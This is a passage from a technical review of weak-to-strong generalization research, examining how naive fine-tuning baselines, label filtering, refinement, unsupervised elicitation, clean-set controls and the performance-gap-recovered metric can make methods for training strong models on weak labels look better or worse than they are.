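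None of the added methods worked in every setting. In preliminary tests, bootstrapping helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on preferences. With smaller students, the confidence loss did slightly worse than naive fine-tuning.

The confidence loss changes the target that the student learns to predict:

target = (1 − *α*) × weak label + *α* × student's own answer

The training target is a weighted average of the weak label, which is a probability, and the student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1. The weight on the student's answer is *α*, which rose from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training for the largest students. If the weak label gives a statement a 30% chance of being true and the student's answer rounds to 1 (true), naive fine-tuning would push the student towards 0.3. With *α* at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so training mostly reinforces the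 student's own answer.

The size of the gain from the confidence loss depends on which naive result is the baseline. Measured from the median of about 25%, the gain is roughly 55 points. In their introduction, Burns and colleagues say that GPT-4 typically recovers about half of the gap when it learns from a GPT-2-level model, and nearly 80% with the confidence loss, a gain of about 30 points.

The method also used information that the naive student's training did not. Burns and colleagues had balanced the datasets so that about half of the answers were "yes", and they set the rounding threshold so that exactly half of the student's own answers in each batch were "yes". Setting the threshold this way made little difference for most models and datasets, but helped significantly in a few cases.

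In bootstrapping, the supervisor trains a slightly larger model, which labels examples for a still larger one, and so on up to the final student. Burns and colleagues used two intermediate models and 50,000 new puzzles at each step. Each model trained on as many weakly labelled puzzles as the naive student, but the whole chain used three times as many. A data-matched baseline would train the naive student on all 150,000 puzzles, though more labels from the same poor supervisor might not have helped much.

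In the preference task, the student first learned to predict the text of the conversations, without being told which reply the raters preferred. Burns and colleagues gave the comparison student the same extra training to keep the upper end of the gap fair. But people or stronger models had written some of the replies, so the student may have learned something from them that a weak supervisor could not have provided.

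### What makes the baseline stronger or weaker

"Naive" describes the labels but does not specify most of the training settings. In the table below, an epoch is one pass through the training examples.

| Task (Burns and colleagues) | Labels | Epochs | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Soft | 2 | Early, judged by held-out weak labels |
| Chess | Hard | 5 | After the last epoch |
| Preferences | Soft | 1 | After the last epoch |

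A hard label gives only the supervisor's answer, so training on hard labels pushes the student as strongly towards guesses as towards confident answers. A soft label is a probability, so it also conveys the supervisor's confidence. This helps only if the supervisor tends to be less confident when it is wrong. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) accordingly lists good calibration, as well as accuracy, among the things a supervisor needs. If a new method uses soft labels and its baseline uses hard ones, some of the gain may come from the soft labels alone.

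Another way to use the supervisor's confidence is to discard its low-confidence labels. Burns and colleagues kept only the most confident 5% to 20% of labels for each answer. This improved on the unfiltered baseline when the labels were only around 60% accurate, but not once they were 70% to 80% accurate.

The length of training matters because a student that fits the weak labels perfectly, on unlimited data, would reproduce its supervisor and recover none of the gap. Burns and colleagues found that when the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell, well before the end of the first epoch. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* also warns against training for too long. Yao and colleagues' theory predicts that the student improves early and then plateaus at a level that depends on the supervisor's bias.

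A developer without correct labels can't see when the student's accuracy peaks during training. Burns and colleagues measured how much this matters by using correct labels to stop training at the best point, which they call cheating. On the language tasks, the student recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than at the end of training, and 10 more than when they used weak labels to decide when to stop. These figures are slightly too high, because the best point on a noisy accuracy curve is partly luck. Even so, researchers who used correct labels to stop training for their own method and weak labels for the baseline could report a gain of around 10 points for a method that had no effect.

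Reduced overfitting also explains part of the confidence loss's advantage over naive training. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, using correct labels instead of weak ones to decide when to stop training added about 15 points to the naive result but only about 5 to the confidence loss result. Ideal stopping for both would therefore have cut the confidence loss's lead by about 10 points. That is about a third of a 30-point lead and under a fifth of a 55-point lead, so the confidence loss must do more than prevent overfitting.

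The learning rate, which sets how much the student changes at each step, has a similar effect. The student may quickly learn the supervisor's errors or lose some of what it knew if the rate is too high, and may not learn the task if it is too low. The best rate also depends on the loss. With *α* at 0.75, the weak labels have a quarter of their usual weight, so a rate that suits the confidence loss may be too high for naive fine-tuning. A method could then appear to help just by slowing the student down, which a lower learning rate would also do.

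Researchers can also use correct labels to choose any of these settings. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they checked results against the correct answers many times while developing their methods. To limit this problem, they tuned on smaller models and eight of the language datasets, and held out the full GPT-4 model and about half of the tasks. The tests on GPT-4 therefore show that the chosen methods carry over to a new model, but they can't show whether naive fine-tuning was tuned as much as those methods.

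Under-tuning the alternatives can also make the baseline look better by comparison. Burns and colleagues tried many other changes, including stronger regularisation, rephrased questions, random label noise and averaging the student's weights over training. Most did not improve on naive fine-tuning, but they note that they didn't tune each one fully and that some might work with more effort.

### When errors are easy to copy

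The baseline depends on both the number and the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. Burns and colleagues created sets of labels with the same accuracy but different errors. When the errors were random, the student could learn the task and ignore them. When the errors followed a simple rule, such as mislabeling the longest questions, the student picked them up much faster.

In the most extreme test, the researchers added the supervisor's answer to the end of every question, so the student could match the supervisor's labels just by reading them. The naive student then recovered about 0.2% of the gap, compared with around 20% on the original tasks. A student trained with the confidence loss recovered about 5% on average, compared with around 80%.

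Larger students usually copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did. Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold for future models learning from people, because they will have been trained on a great deal of human writing and may be very good at predicting human errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports a related pattern with open models: the student gained more on tasks where it and its supervisor were less alike. A baseline measured with one pair of models can therefore be a poor guide to the baseline for another pair, even if the supervisors are equally accurate.

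### How an under-tuned baseline creates a gain

Suppose a new method is exactly as good as naive fine-tuning, and scores vary randomly between runs with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The researchers run the baseline once, try several settings for the method, and report the best test score. The supervisor's score and the score of the student trained on correct labels are 10 points apart.

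| Settings tried for the method | Average apparent gain | As a share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0% |
| 4 | 2.1 | 21% |
| 8 | 2.8 | 28% |
| 16 | 3.5 | 35% |

Choosing the setting on separate validation questions would remove this illusion, but not the real advantage that comes from finding settings that work better. Removing that advantage requires a similar search for the baseline.

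*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports enough detail to show how much such choices matter. The supervisors were Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek 7B, and their students were the 70B and 67B models from the same families. Each supervisor answered every mathematics question ten times, and its student trained only on questions where the most common answer made up at least a set share of the ten. The researchers tried seven or eight thresholds for each pair of models. The table gives the students' accuracy on 500 questions from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems.

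| Training data | Llama 3 student | DeepSeek student |
|---|---|---|
| Naive fine-tuning | 27.2% | 16.8% |
| At least 30% agreement | 27.2% | 21.2% |
| At least 40% | 29.8% | 19.6% |
| At least 50% | 30.0% | 17.6% |
| At least 60% | 31.4% | 15.8% |
| At least 70% | 34.4% | 16.4% |
| At least 80% | 33.2% | 15.0% |
| At least 90% | 32.6% | 12.0% |
| Full agreement | 22.6% | Not reported |
| Correct answers | 33.2% | 19.6% |

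With the best threshold for each pair, filtering beats the baseline by 7.2 points for Llama and 4.4 for DeepSeek. These gains disappear when each pair uses the other's best threshold. Llama's best threshold, 70%, leaves the DeepSeek student slightly below its baseline, and DeepSeek's, 30%, gives the Llama student no gain.

Shi and colleagues describe no separate validation set for choosing thresholds, though they acknowledge that the best threshold varies between tasks and that choosing it automatically remains unsolved. The scores change fairly smoothly with the threshold, which suggests the differences are not all noise. A stricter filter makes the labels more accurate but removes the harder questions, and the two pairs seem to need a different balance between label accuracy and question difficulty.

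On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the choice of threshold mattered less. Every threshold beat the baseline, by 3 to 5 points for Llama and 5 to 9 for DeepSeek. But filtering may not account for all of the gain. As Shi and colleagues describe the methods, the naive student learned from answers the supervisor generated, while the filtered versions used the most common of ten answers, which is usually more accurate than a single answer even without filtering. Even the loosest filter provided over 70% of the best filter's gain for both pairs. Training a student on the voted answers to every question would show how much of the gain comes from filtering.

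Shi and colleagues then had the partly trained student answer the questions they had discarded, and trained again with its more confident answers included. This second stage usually improved the results, but it involved another search over thresholds. On SciQ, a set of science questions, both stages together beat naive fine-tuning by only 0.6 points for one student and 1.1 for another, using the training settings from OpenAI's public code.

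### EleutherAI's experiments with open models

The interpretability team at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested naive fine-tuning and a range of alternatives with open models. Qwen1.5 0.5B was the supervisor and Llama 3 8B was the student. The team used 25 language datasets, most of them from the original study, and set aside four on which every model was almost perfect. They trained for three epochs and used held-out weak labels for early stopping, so they didn't need correct labels for that step.

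The student outperformed its supervisor on all 21 remaining datasets. This confirms the original finding with different models that anyone can download, so the result doesn't seem to depend on anything special about OpenAI's models on these tasks.

The alternatives did much less well:

- The student relabelled its own training data, and a fresh copy learned from the new labels. Two rounds of this brought no consistent improvement.
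- Two new losses, one rewarding confident predictions in a different way and the other skipping examples the student was already sure of, were not convincingly better than the ordinary loss.
- Simple classifiers, built on the student's internal activations, predicted the answers directly, replaced the weak labels or picked out suspicious ones to discard. All of these did poorly overall, although some beat the student on a few datasets.

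The confidence loss of Burns and colleagues came closest to succeeding, beating the ordinary loss on 16 of the 21 datasets. If each dataset were a coin toss, 16 or more wins would happen only about 1.3% of the time. But EleutherAI's two tests, which also take the size of each difference into account, gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079. The confidence loss therefore seems to have had smaller margins in its wins than in its defeats. EleutherAI also tried several other methods, which makes it more likely that at least one would do well by chance.

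EleutherAI suggests that naive fine-tuning may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. Another explanation is that the two models were too close in size for the confidence loss to matter. By EleutherAI's estimate, Burns and colleagues also found little effect for models of roughly these sizes, and their large gains came from much bigger students. The experiments are therefore consistent with the 2023 result, but they show that it can't be assumed to hold for smaller models.

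Unless they said otherwise, the team included the confidence loss in their training. Some of the other alternatives may therefore have been compared with a slightly improved version of naive fine-tuning.

### Newer losses and a fairer control

Later work found similar results. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) compared naive fine-tuning with five other losses on three datasets, using the default settings from OpenAI's code. The student was Qwen-14B and the supervisor was either GPT-2 or Qwen-1.8B. The other losses outperformed naive fine-tuning in 21 of the 30 comparisons.

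The results varied widely between datasets. With the GPT-2 supervisor, the confidence loss raised accuracy on SciQ from 77.9% to 82.2% but lowered it on BoolQ from 65.9% to 62.2%, below the supervisor's 64.9%. Only one alternative, a loss based on reverse KL divergence, beat naive fine-tuning in all six settings, by about 1 point on average. This loss penalises the student most for giving high probability to answers that the supervisor gave low probability.

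Lang and colleagues' method outperformed every loss function in every setting. Their student also learns to predict whether it can answer a question correctly. It trains on its own answers when it is confident, and otherwise on weak labels adjusted to agree better with those of similar questions. However, learning to predict this requires correct answers to questions from another dataset, ARC, which the naive student is not given.

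One of their own tests is a better control. It gives a student the same ARC training alongside the ordinary weak labels, but does not use the predictions to choose between labels. The table shows accuracy with the Qwen-1.8B supervisor.

| Dataset | Naive fine-tuning | Weak labels plus ARC training | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 88.1% | 90.0% | 90.6% |
| BoolQ | 80.9% | 82.6% | 83.4% |
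| CosmosQA | 81.4% | 82.3% | 83.9% |

The full method beats naive fine-tuning by an average of 2.5 points, but it beats the student with the same ARC training by only 1.0. About 60% of the apparent gain therefore remains without any label selection. Lang and colleagues present this test as evidence that their selection step is important. It does suggest that selection helps, but by much less than the comparison with naive fine-tuning implies.

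### Limits of naive training and label refinement

Other methods have the strong model improve the labels before training on them. In label refinement, the strong model reads some of the supervisor's answers as examples or hints, writes new answers, and trains on those. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) asked in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* whether refinement could ever recover the strong model's full capabilities.

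They treat a model as a mixture of several ways of answering, which they call latent concepts. The strong model can use the desired concept well but doesn't use it often enough. The supervisor uses that concept as often as it should, but makes mistakes. In their version of naive training, the strong model fits a combination of its original data and the weak labels, so it keeps some of the error in each.

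Refinement does better because the strong model writes the answers itself and uses the weak labels only to infer which way of answering the supervisor intends. But the inference is imperfect. Let *q*(*k*) be the share of answers that should follow concept *k*, and *P*(*j* | *k*) the probability that the strong model infers concept *j* when the right one is *k*. The share of refined answers that follow concept *j* is then:

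refined share of *j* = sum over *k* of *q*(*k*) × *P*(*j* | *k*)

If every answer should follow the desired concept and the strong model recognises it 90% of the time, 10% of the refined answers will follow a different concept. Collecting more refined answers of the same kind doesn't change this share, which is why Somerstep and colleagues call the error irreducible.

They prove that a different procedure could avoid it. This procedure would identify the concepts separately in both models' data, match them up, and combine the strong model's version of each concept with the supervisor's proportions. They describe it as idealised and possibly impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning, and use it to show that better methods could exist. The proof depends on their assumptions about how language models work, and it doesn't establish how large the remaining error is. A method could recover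 95% of the gap and still have some of this error.

Their experiments fit the theory but are small. In one, GPT-4o-mini learned a persona from weaker models. Naive fine-tuning reduced its accuracy, refinement preserved its accuracy but didn't fully transfer the persona, and a simplified version of the ideal procedure preserved accuracy and fully transferred the persona. In another, GPT-3.5 Turbo learned from weaker models' answers to GSM8K problems. Refinement beat naive fine-tuning but did worse than training on GPT-4o's answers. Somerstep and colleagues also call this last condition an oracle, although it tests the effect of better labels rather than their ideal procedure.

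Comparisons with rival methods are also harder when the student is a commercial model. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024), which introduced one of the refinement methods, used a substitute for the confidence loss because outsiders couldn't change how OpenAI's models were trained. The substitute gave the student two answers to every question, one from the supervisor and one from the strong model. This improved accuracy but transferred less of the desired style. Outperforming the substitute is weaker evidence than outperforming the confidence loss itself.

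The students in these experiments also differ from those of Burns and colleagues, who started from models that had only been pretrained. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini were finished chat models that could already answer many of the questions, and training such a model on a weaker model's answers can make it worse. So a method that beats naive fine-tuning may have taught the student something, or may only have done less damage. Telling which happened requires the student's score from before it was trained on any weak labels.

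## What the strong model can do without the weak labels

If the student's ability comes from pretraining, as Burns and colleagues suggest, the student may have learned little more from the weak labels than the format of the answer. Comparing the student with its weak supervisor can't show whether this happened. Finding out requires the strong model's score with other labels or with none.

| Reference for the strong model | What the model gets | Explanation it tests |
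|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | Only the question | The model could already do the task |
| Few-shot prompting with random labels | A few examples with arbitrary answers | It only needed to see the format |
| Few-shot prompting with weak labels | A few examples answered by the supervisor | A handful of weak labels was enough |
| Unsupervised elicitation | Unlabelled questions, which it labels itself | It could have supplied its own labels |
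| Fine-tuning on the clean set | The correct labels that trained the supervisor | The weak supervisor was an unnecessary step |

### Prompting instead of training

*Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (Yang, Ma and Liu, 2024) gives an early example of the first and third references. The strong model, Llama 2 70B, which had only been pretrained, learned to solve GSM8K problems from solutions written by smaller models. The table shows the results with Gemma 2B, the weakest of the three supervisors on these problems.

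| Condition | Accuracy | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model, zero-shot | 12.4% | −27% |
| Strong model, zero-shot, told to reason step by step | 18.4% | −15% |
| Weak supervisor | 25.2% | 0% |
| Naive fine-tuning | 29.0% | 8% |
| Fine-tuning on filtered weak solutions | 42.9% | 38% |
| Strong model, four weak solutions in the prompt | 56.5% | 67% |
| Fine-tuning on the strong model's own few-shot solutions | 58.6% | 71% |
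| Fine-tuning on correct solutions | About 72% | 100% |

Naive fine-tuning improved on the zero-shot scores by 11 to 17 points, but putting four of Gemma's solutions in the prompt, with no training, beat naive fine-tuning by 27 points. The strong model could evidently do much of this task already. The zero-shot prompts didn't elicit that ability, and training on thousands of Gemma's solutions mostly taught the model to imitate them. Yang and colleagues left the zero-shot scores out of their main results because those scores were much lower than the few-shot ones.

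Filtering the weak data helped, but the filter relied on the strong model. It kept a weak solution only if its final answer matched the one the strong model gave with the four-example prompt. Even then, the trained model did worse than the strong model with the prompt alone.

Yang and colleagues report that the first stage of their method beats naive fine-tuning by 27 points, but the resulting model scored 56.0%, slightly less than prompting alone. A second stage, which trains the model to prefer solutions that reach its own most common answer, raised this to 64.5%. Choosing better examples for the prompt raised the score for prompting alone to 64.1%, though Yang and colleagues acknowledge that finding good examples isn't trivial in this setting.

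The weak solutions mattered more when the supervisor was better. Mistral 7B scored 59.5% on its own, and naive fine-tuning on its solutions reached 61.3%, only a point below fine-tuning on the strong model's own few-shot solutions.

Prompting isn't always the stronger reference. In preliminary tests with the newer Llama 3 70B, Yang and colleagues found that prompting brought out most of what the model could do on school and competition mathematics, and that further training added little or did harm. They therefore moved to the much harder problems in OlympicArena, where the prompt with weak examples scored 8.6%, below both the weak supervisor (11.8%) and naive fine-tuning (12.5%). The difference between prompting and naive fine-tuning is 12 of the 313 test questions. A study that reports only one prompting baseline may easily have picked the weaker one.

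### Labels the strong model writes itself

Unsupervised elicitation removes the weak supervisor entirely. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a pretrained model label a set of examples and then trained it on those labels. Their algorithm searches for the labels with the highest score:

score = *α* × (sum of the log probabilities of each label, given all the others) − number of contradictions

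The first term is high when the model can predict each label from the rest, which suggests that the labels follow one concept the model has already learned. The second term counts logical conflicts, such as when two different answers to the same question are both marked true. Without this second term, the search can end with the same label on every example. The weight *α* balances the two terms. The search starts from about eight random labels, then adds or revises one label at a time, repairs any contradictions, and usually keeps a change only if the score rises.

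| Task | Accuracy with reference labels | Accuracy with the model's own labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to GSM8K problems | 78.1% (correct labels) | 77.0% |
| Judging answers in TruthfulQA | 92.0% (correct labels) | 90.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 65.5% (crowd workers' labels) | 68.0% |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% (correct labels) | 79.7% |

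With zero-shot prompting, the same pretrained models scored only 48%, 60% and 50% on the first three tasks. A zero-shot score near chance is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks an ability.

The blog task is the closest to weak-to-strong training, because people are bad at it. Five annotators scored 60% on a test sample. If we treat them as the weak supervisor and the model given correct labels as the ceiling, the model recovered 96% of the gap using only its own labels. Ignoring the weak labels would therefore have worked better than a weak-to-strong method that recovered 90% of the gap, a result that would otherwise look excellent. Prompting the model with the annotators' labels did much worse, but this was a hard test of weak supervision, because there were only 48 of these labels and 54% were correct.

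The strong model's own labels did less well against better human labels. Wen and colleagues also trained reward models on 5,000 pairs of chatbot replies. With Claude 4 Sonnet as the base model, training on production-quality human labels gave higher average accuracy than training on the model's own labels. On two difficult test sets, the reward model trained on human labels reached 66%, while most of the others were close to chance. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, training on the model's own labels gave slightly better results.

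The method also fails when the pretrained model has no basis for picking out the intended concept. In a test designed to be impossible, the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, and the model's own labels were no more accurate than guessing. Even an unreliable supervisor could have helped if they knew about this preference.

More realistic data can cause similar trouble. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested prompting methods and simple classifiers built on a model's activations. Their baselines included few-shot prompts with random labels, and few-shot prompts with correct labels served as one ceiling. They then made the data harder in three ways:

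- They added a conspicuous feature that had nothing to do with correctness. When the prompt said that a character agreed with one of two mathematical solutions, most methods lost over 10 points of accuracy. On politicians' statements, nearly all the methods sorted by political leaning even when the prompt asked about factual accuracy.
- They made the training examples lopsided. When 99% or 100% of the unlabelled command sequences were safe, methods that learned from them were poor at recognising malicious ones.
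- They mixed in political value judgments, which have no correct answer. The methods were about as confident on these as on mathematics.

No method did reliably well on any of the three. Canavan and colleagues add that such failures could go unnoticed in real use, where nobody has correct labels to check against. Weak labels could help in the first case by indicating which feature matters, but the study doesn't show this because it included no weak-to-strong methods.

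### What the student had already read

Burns and colleagues (2023) raised a related concern, which they called pretraining leakage. Their strong models had read large amounts of text by people who could do the test tasks well, which may have made human-level ability unusually easy to elicit with weak labels. Superhuman abilities wouldn't appear in the training text in the same way, so future supervisors might find them harder to elicit.

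Leakage in this sense includes more than having seen the test questions. Wen and colleagues discuss that narrower problem and give several reasons not to worry much about it. One is that zero-shot scores were close to chance, but this reason is weak because their own results show that a model can score near chance and still have the ability. A better reason is that Claude 4 Sonnet's pretraining text did not include the data for their chatbot experiment. But neither reason rules out the broader kind of leakage, because the model had still read many human judgments about what makes a good reply. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) therefore describes such methods as semi-supervised once pretraining is taken into account.

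In the image experiment by Burns and colleagues, the student's pretrained part had learned from unlabeled images, yet the student still recovered 42% of the performance gap. Leakage of human answers therefore can't explain every weak-to-strong result, though it may explain much of the success on language tasks.

Yao and colleagues found that students need enough pretraining to beat their supervisors. They tested 154 checkpoints of Pythia 6.9B and 317 of OLMo 7B. Each learned from a 1B model of the same family to predict which of two replies was more helpful or more harmless. Roughly the first 15 Pythia checkpoints failed to beat their supervisor. Accuracy then rose and eventually levelled off, with some fluctuation.

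The student was a frozen model with a small trained classifier on top, so every feature it used came from pretraining. How well a simple classifier could detect the concept from a model's activations was also a good predictor of the model's later weak-to-strong score, with an *R*² of about 0.90 for Pythia on harmlessness. These results show that pretraining was necessary in this setting, but not how much of the student's gain came from pretraining and how much from the weak labels. They also don't separate the effect of leaked human answers from that of more general learning, which would require a model pretrained without good human examples of the task.

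Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, offer a mathematical account of how pretraining and weak labels could work together. In their model, pretraining has narrowed the target concept to a small family of possible directions among the strong model's features, and the weak labels identify the right one. The number of examples needed then depends on the size of this family instead of the full complexity of the input. On this account, the weak labels provide more than a format, but pretraining has already done most of the search.

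### The supervisor's own clean labels

A developer who had the correct labels that trained the supervisor could skip the supervisor and train the strong model on them directly. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, measure the difference with what they call the outperforming ratio:

outperforming ratio = error of the strong model trained on the small clean set / error of the weak-to-strong student

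Error here is the average squared distance from the true value. The student is the better model when the ratio is above 1. When the ratio is below 1, training on the clean set gives a better model and also costs less.

PGR can look good even when this ratio is below 1. Yang and colleagues' second-stage model, trained under Gemma's supervision, solved 64.5% of the GSM8K problems and recovered 84% of the gap. They didn't train the strong model on Gemma's clean set, but we can estimate how it would have scored. That set had 7,000 correct solutions, and the ceiling model scored about 72% after training on another 7,000 of the same kind. If Gemma's set would have worked equally well, the strong model would have gotten about 28% of the problems wrong, compared with 35.5% under Gemma's supervision, which gives a ratio of about 0.79.

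The same reasoning applies whenever researchers split the data into equal halves, as Burns and colleagues did for their language tasks. The clean-set control then nearly matches the ceiling, so any student that recovers less than the whole gap will have a ratio below 1. The control is more informative when the clean set is much smaller than the weakly labelled set.

Dong and colleagues worked out when a student can win in that case, using a simplified model in which fine-tuning fits a linear rule to features from pretraining. The correct labels contain some random noise. Let *n* be the number of clean labels, *N* the number of weak labels, and *d*ₛ and *d*_w the numbers of feature dimensions the strong and weak models use. Let *o* be the overlap between the two sets of features. If both models' features are good enough for the task, the errors are proportional to:

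student: [*o* + (*d*ₛ / *N*)(*d*_w − *o*)] / (*n* − *d*_w − 1)

strong model on the clean set: *d*ₛ / (*n* − *d*ₛ − 1)

The student inherits the supervisor's errors where their features overlap. Elsewhere, those errors act as random noise and average out as *N* grows. With 601 clean labels, 10,000 weak labels, 100 strong dimensions and 200 weak dimensions, the student recovers 55% of the gap when the overlap is 90, and the ratio is 0.88. When the overlap is 10, it recovers 96% and the ratio is 6.7. Weak labels can therefore be more useful than the clean labels used to train the supervisor, because the supervisor applies what it learned to many new examples and the student filters out some of its mistakes.

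Experiments on estimating people's ages from photographs followed the same pattern. Compared with the clean-set model, the student did better when its features differed more from the supervisor's and when Dong and colleagues added noise to the labels. As the clean set grew, the student's advantage shrank, and with enough clean labels the strong model did better without a weak supervisor.

Abilities outside the target task may also matter. Awano and Suzuki prove that, in their model, weak-to-strong training preserves the student's other abilities, while ordinary fine-tuning can erase them. But the two procedures also differ in their inputs and in how they transform the labels, so the proof doesn't show that the weak labels are what preserves those abilities.

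### When nobody has clean labels

The main objection to the clean-set control is that real supervisors may have no clean labels. A doctor's judgment comes from years of training and practice, which a developer can't give a model as a set of correct answers. In the experiments, clean labels are often a convenient way to produce a supervisor with a certain level of skill. If nobody could label the target task correctly, the control uses information that a developer wouldn't have, and losing to it is weak evidence about whether the method would be useful.

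The control is fair when a developer could get some correct labels, for instance by paying experts to settle a few hundred cases or by waiting for events to reveal the answer. It is also fair when the method needs correct labels to choose settings, decide when to stop or train part of the system. In those cases, the control should give the strong model the same number of correct labels to use directly.

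Many real tasks have correct labels only for the easier questions, and a suitable control trains the strong model on those. Canavan and colleagues trained a classifier on the activations of Llama 3.1 70B using only labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. It separated safe from malicious command sequences with a score of 0.87, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. None of the other methods they tested exceeded 0.75 when the unlabelled examples were almost all safe. The same approach scored only 0.67 with the 8B version.

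Prompting and self-labelling need no correct labels, so the objection is not a reason to leave them out. But researchers have to choose the prompts and settings without looking at the correct answers, or these controls will gain the same unrealistic advantage.

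## How the floor and ceiling set the performance-gap-recovered score

Weak-to-strong papers usually compress their results into one number, the performance gap recovered (PGR), which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023:

PGR = (*S* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*)

*S* is the strong student's score, *W* is the floor and *C* is the ceiling. In the original version, the floor is the weak supervisor's test score, and the ceiling is the score of the same strong model after training on correct labels. A student that scores the same as its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that matches the ceiling has a PGR of 1.

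Suppose a student scores 66%.

| Floor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 66% | 80% | 6 / 20 = 0.30 |
| 60% | 66% | 72% | 6 / 12 = 0.50 |
| 64% | 66% | 80% | 2 / 16 = 0.125 |

The student gives the same answers in every row, but its PGR varies fourfold. A researcher could move from the first row to the second by training the ceiling model badly, and to the third by using a better reference score for the floor.

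### How much each score matters

Differentiating the formula gives the effect of a small change in each score. The last column shows these effects for the first row of the table above.

| Score that changes | Change in PGR per unit | Effect of one extra point |
|---|---|---|
| Student | 1 / (*C* − *W*) | +0.050 |
| Floor | (*S* − *C*) / (*C* − *W*)² | −0.035 |
| Ceiling | −(*S* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*)² | −0.015 |

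The floor *W* appears in both the numerator and the denominator of PGR, so the quotient rule gives the derivative with respect to *W* as [−(*C* − *W*) + (*S* − *W*)] / (*C* − *W*)². The *W* terms in the numerator cancel, leaving *S* − *C*. The floor and ceiling derivatives are slopes at one point, so they only roughly predict the effect of large changes. In the example, lowering the ceiling by 8 points raised PGR by 0.20, while the slope predicts 0.12.

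The floor's effect also equals −(1 − PGR) / (*C* − *W*), and the ceiling's equals −PGR / (*C* − *W*). So the floor matters most when the student has barely improved on its supervisor, and the ceiling matters most when the student has almost reached it. A claim of nearly full recovery therefore depends heavily on how well the researchers trained the ceiling model.

The three effects add up to zero, so adding a point to every score leaves PGR unchanged. Switching from accuracy to error rate, or correcting for guessing, makes no difference either. A measure that isn't a straight-line function of accuracy does change PGR. With log odds, the 0.30 in the example becomes 0.26.

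### Why a narrow gap makes PGR unreliable

All three scores are estimates, and PGR inherits their errors. Its approximate standard error is:

SE ≈ √*V* / (*C* − *W*)

*V* = Var(*S*) + (1 − PGR)² Var(*W*) + PGR² Var(*C*) − 2(1 − PGR) Cov(*S*, *W*) − 2 PGR Cov(*S*, *C*) + 2 PGR (1 − PGR) Cov(*W*, *C*)

Var is the variance of a score, the square of its standard error. Cov is the covariance of two scores, which is positive if they tend to err in the same direction. If each model answers a different set of questions, the covariances are zero. If all three answer the same questions, an unusually hard set lowers all their scores, and part of the error cancels.

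The next table assumes a floor of 60%, a true PGR of 0.30 and 1,000 test questions per model. The last column assumes a correlation of 0.5 between any two models' results on the same question.

| Ceiling | Gap | Standard error, separate questions | Standard error, shared questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 points | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 70% | 10 points | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| 65% | 5 points | 0.39 | 0.27 |
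| 62% | 2 points | 0.97 | 0.69 |

With a 5-point gap and shared questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.24 to 0.84, which is too wide to be of much use. With a 2-point gap, the approximation breaks down, because the ceiling would fall below the floor by chance about one time in ten. Researchers can avoid the approximation by bootstrapping, which means resampling the test questions with replacement, rescoring all three models and recomputing PGR, thousands of times.

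A narrow gap between floor and ceiling isn't unusual. In the 2026 mathematics study by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, the gap was 4.7 percentage points, so a one-point change in accuracy changed PGR by about 21 percentage points.

The table covers only the variation that comes from the choice of test questions. Scores also vary between training runs. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found this by training each student three times. One task was to pick out details from requests to a home assistant. With OPT-1.3B as the supervisor, the student's score had a standard deviation of 5.9 points across runs, and the gap between floor and ceiling was 8.3 points. The reported PGR was −0.07 ± 0.72. Dividing 5.9 by 8.3 gives almost exactly 0.72, so the reported spread appears to include only variation in the student's score, not in the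 floor or ceiling.

### Choosing the floor

The supervisor's test score isn't always a good measure of label quality. It usually understates the quality of voted labels, such as those Shi and colleagues gave their filtered students, so a student that only copied those labels could have a positive PGR. The natural floor is the test score of the whole labelling procedure, in this case the vote.

The accuracy of the training labels is a poor choice of floor when researchers have filtered them. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict from a supervisor's internal activations whether each of its labels was correct. They kept the labels that the network rated most likely to be correct. In one experiment, the supervisor solved 6.9% of chess test puzzles, but about 95% of the kept labels were right, partly because the filter favoured easier puzzles.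 A floor of 95% would have been far above the ceiling, which was about 40% for the largest student.

Their own floor is the strong model's score before any training on the task. Unlike the original PGR, a score with this floor measures how much the weak labels added to what the strong model could already do. The figures for OLMo2-13B, an open model supervised by OLMo2-1B, show that the choice of floor can make a result look much worse or much better.

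| Task | Weak labels | Gap recovered, untrained student as floor | Gap recovered, supervisor as floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Unfiltered | 12% | 83% |
| General knowledge | Filtered | 96% | 99% |
| Chess puzzles | Unfiltered | 70% | 38% |
| Chess puzzles | Filtered | 76% | 50% |

On general knowledge, the supervisor scored 43.1% and the untrained student 73.8%. Training on unfiltered weak labels raised the student's score by only 0.9 points, to 74.7%. Nearly all of the 83% performance-gap-recovered score in the last column therefore comes from what the student knew before this training.

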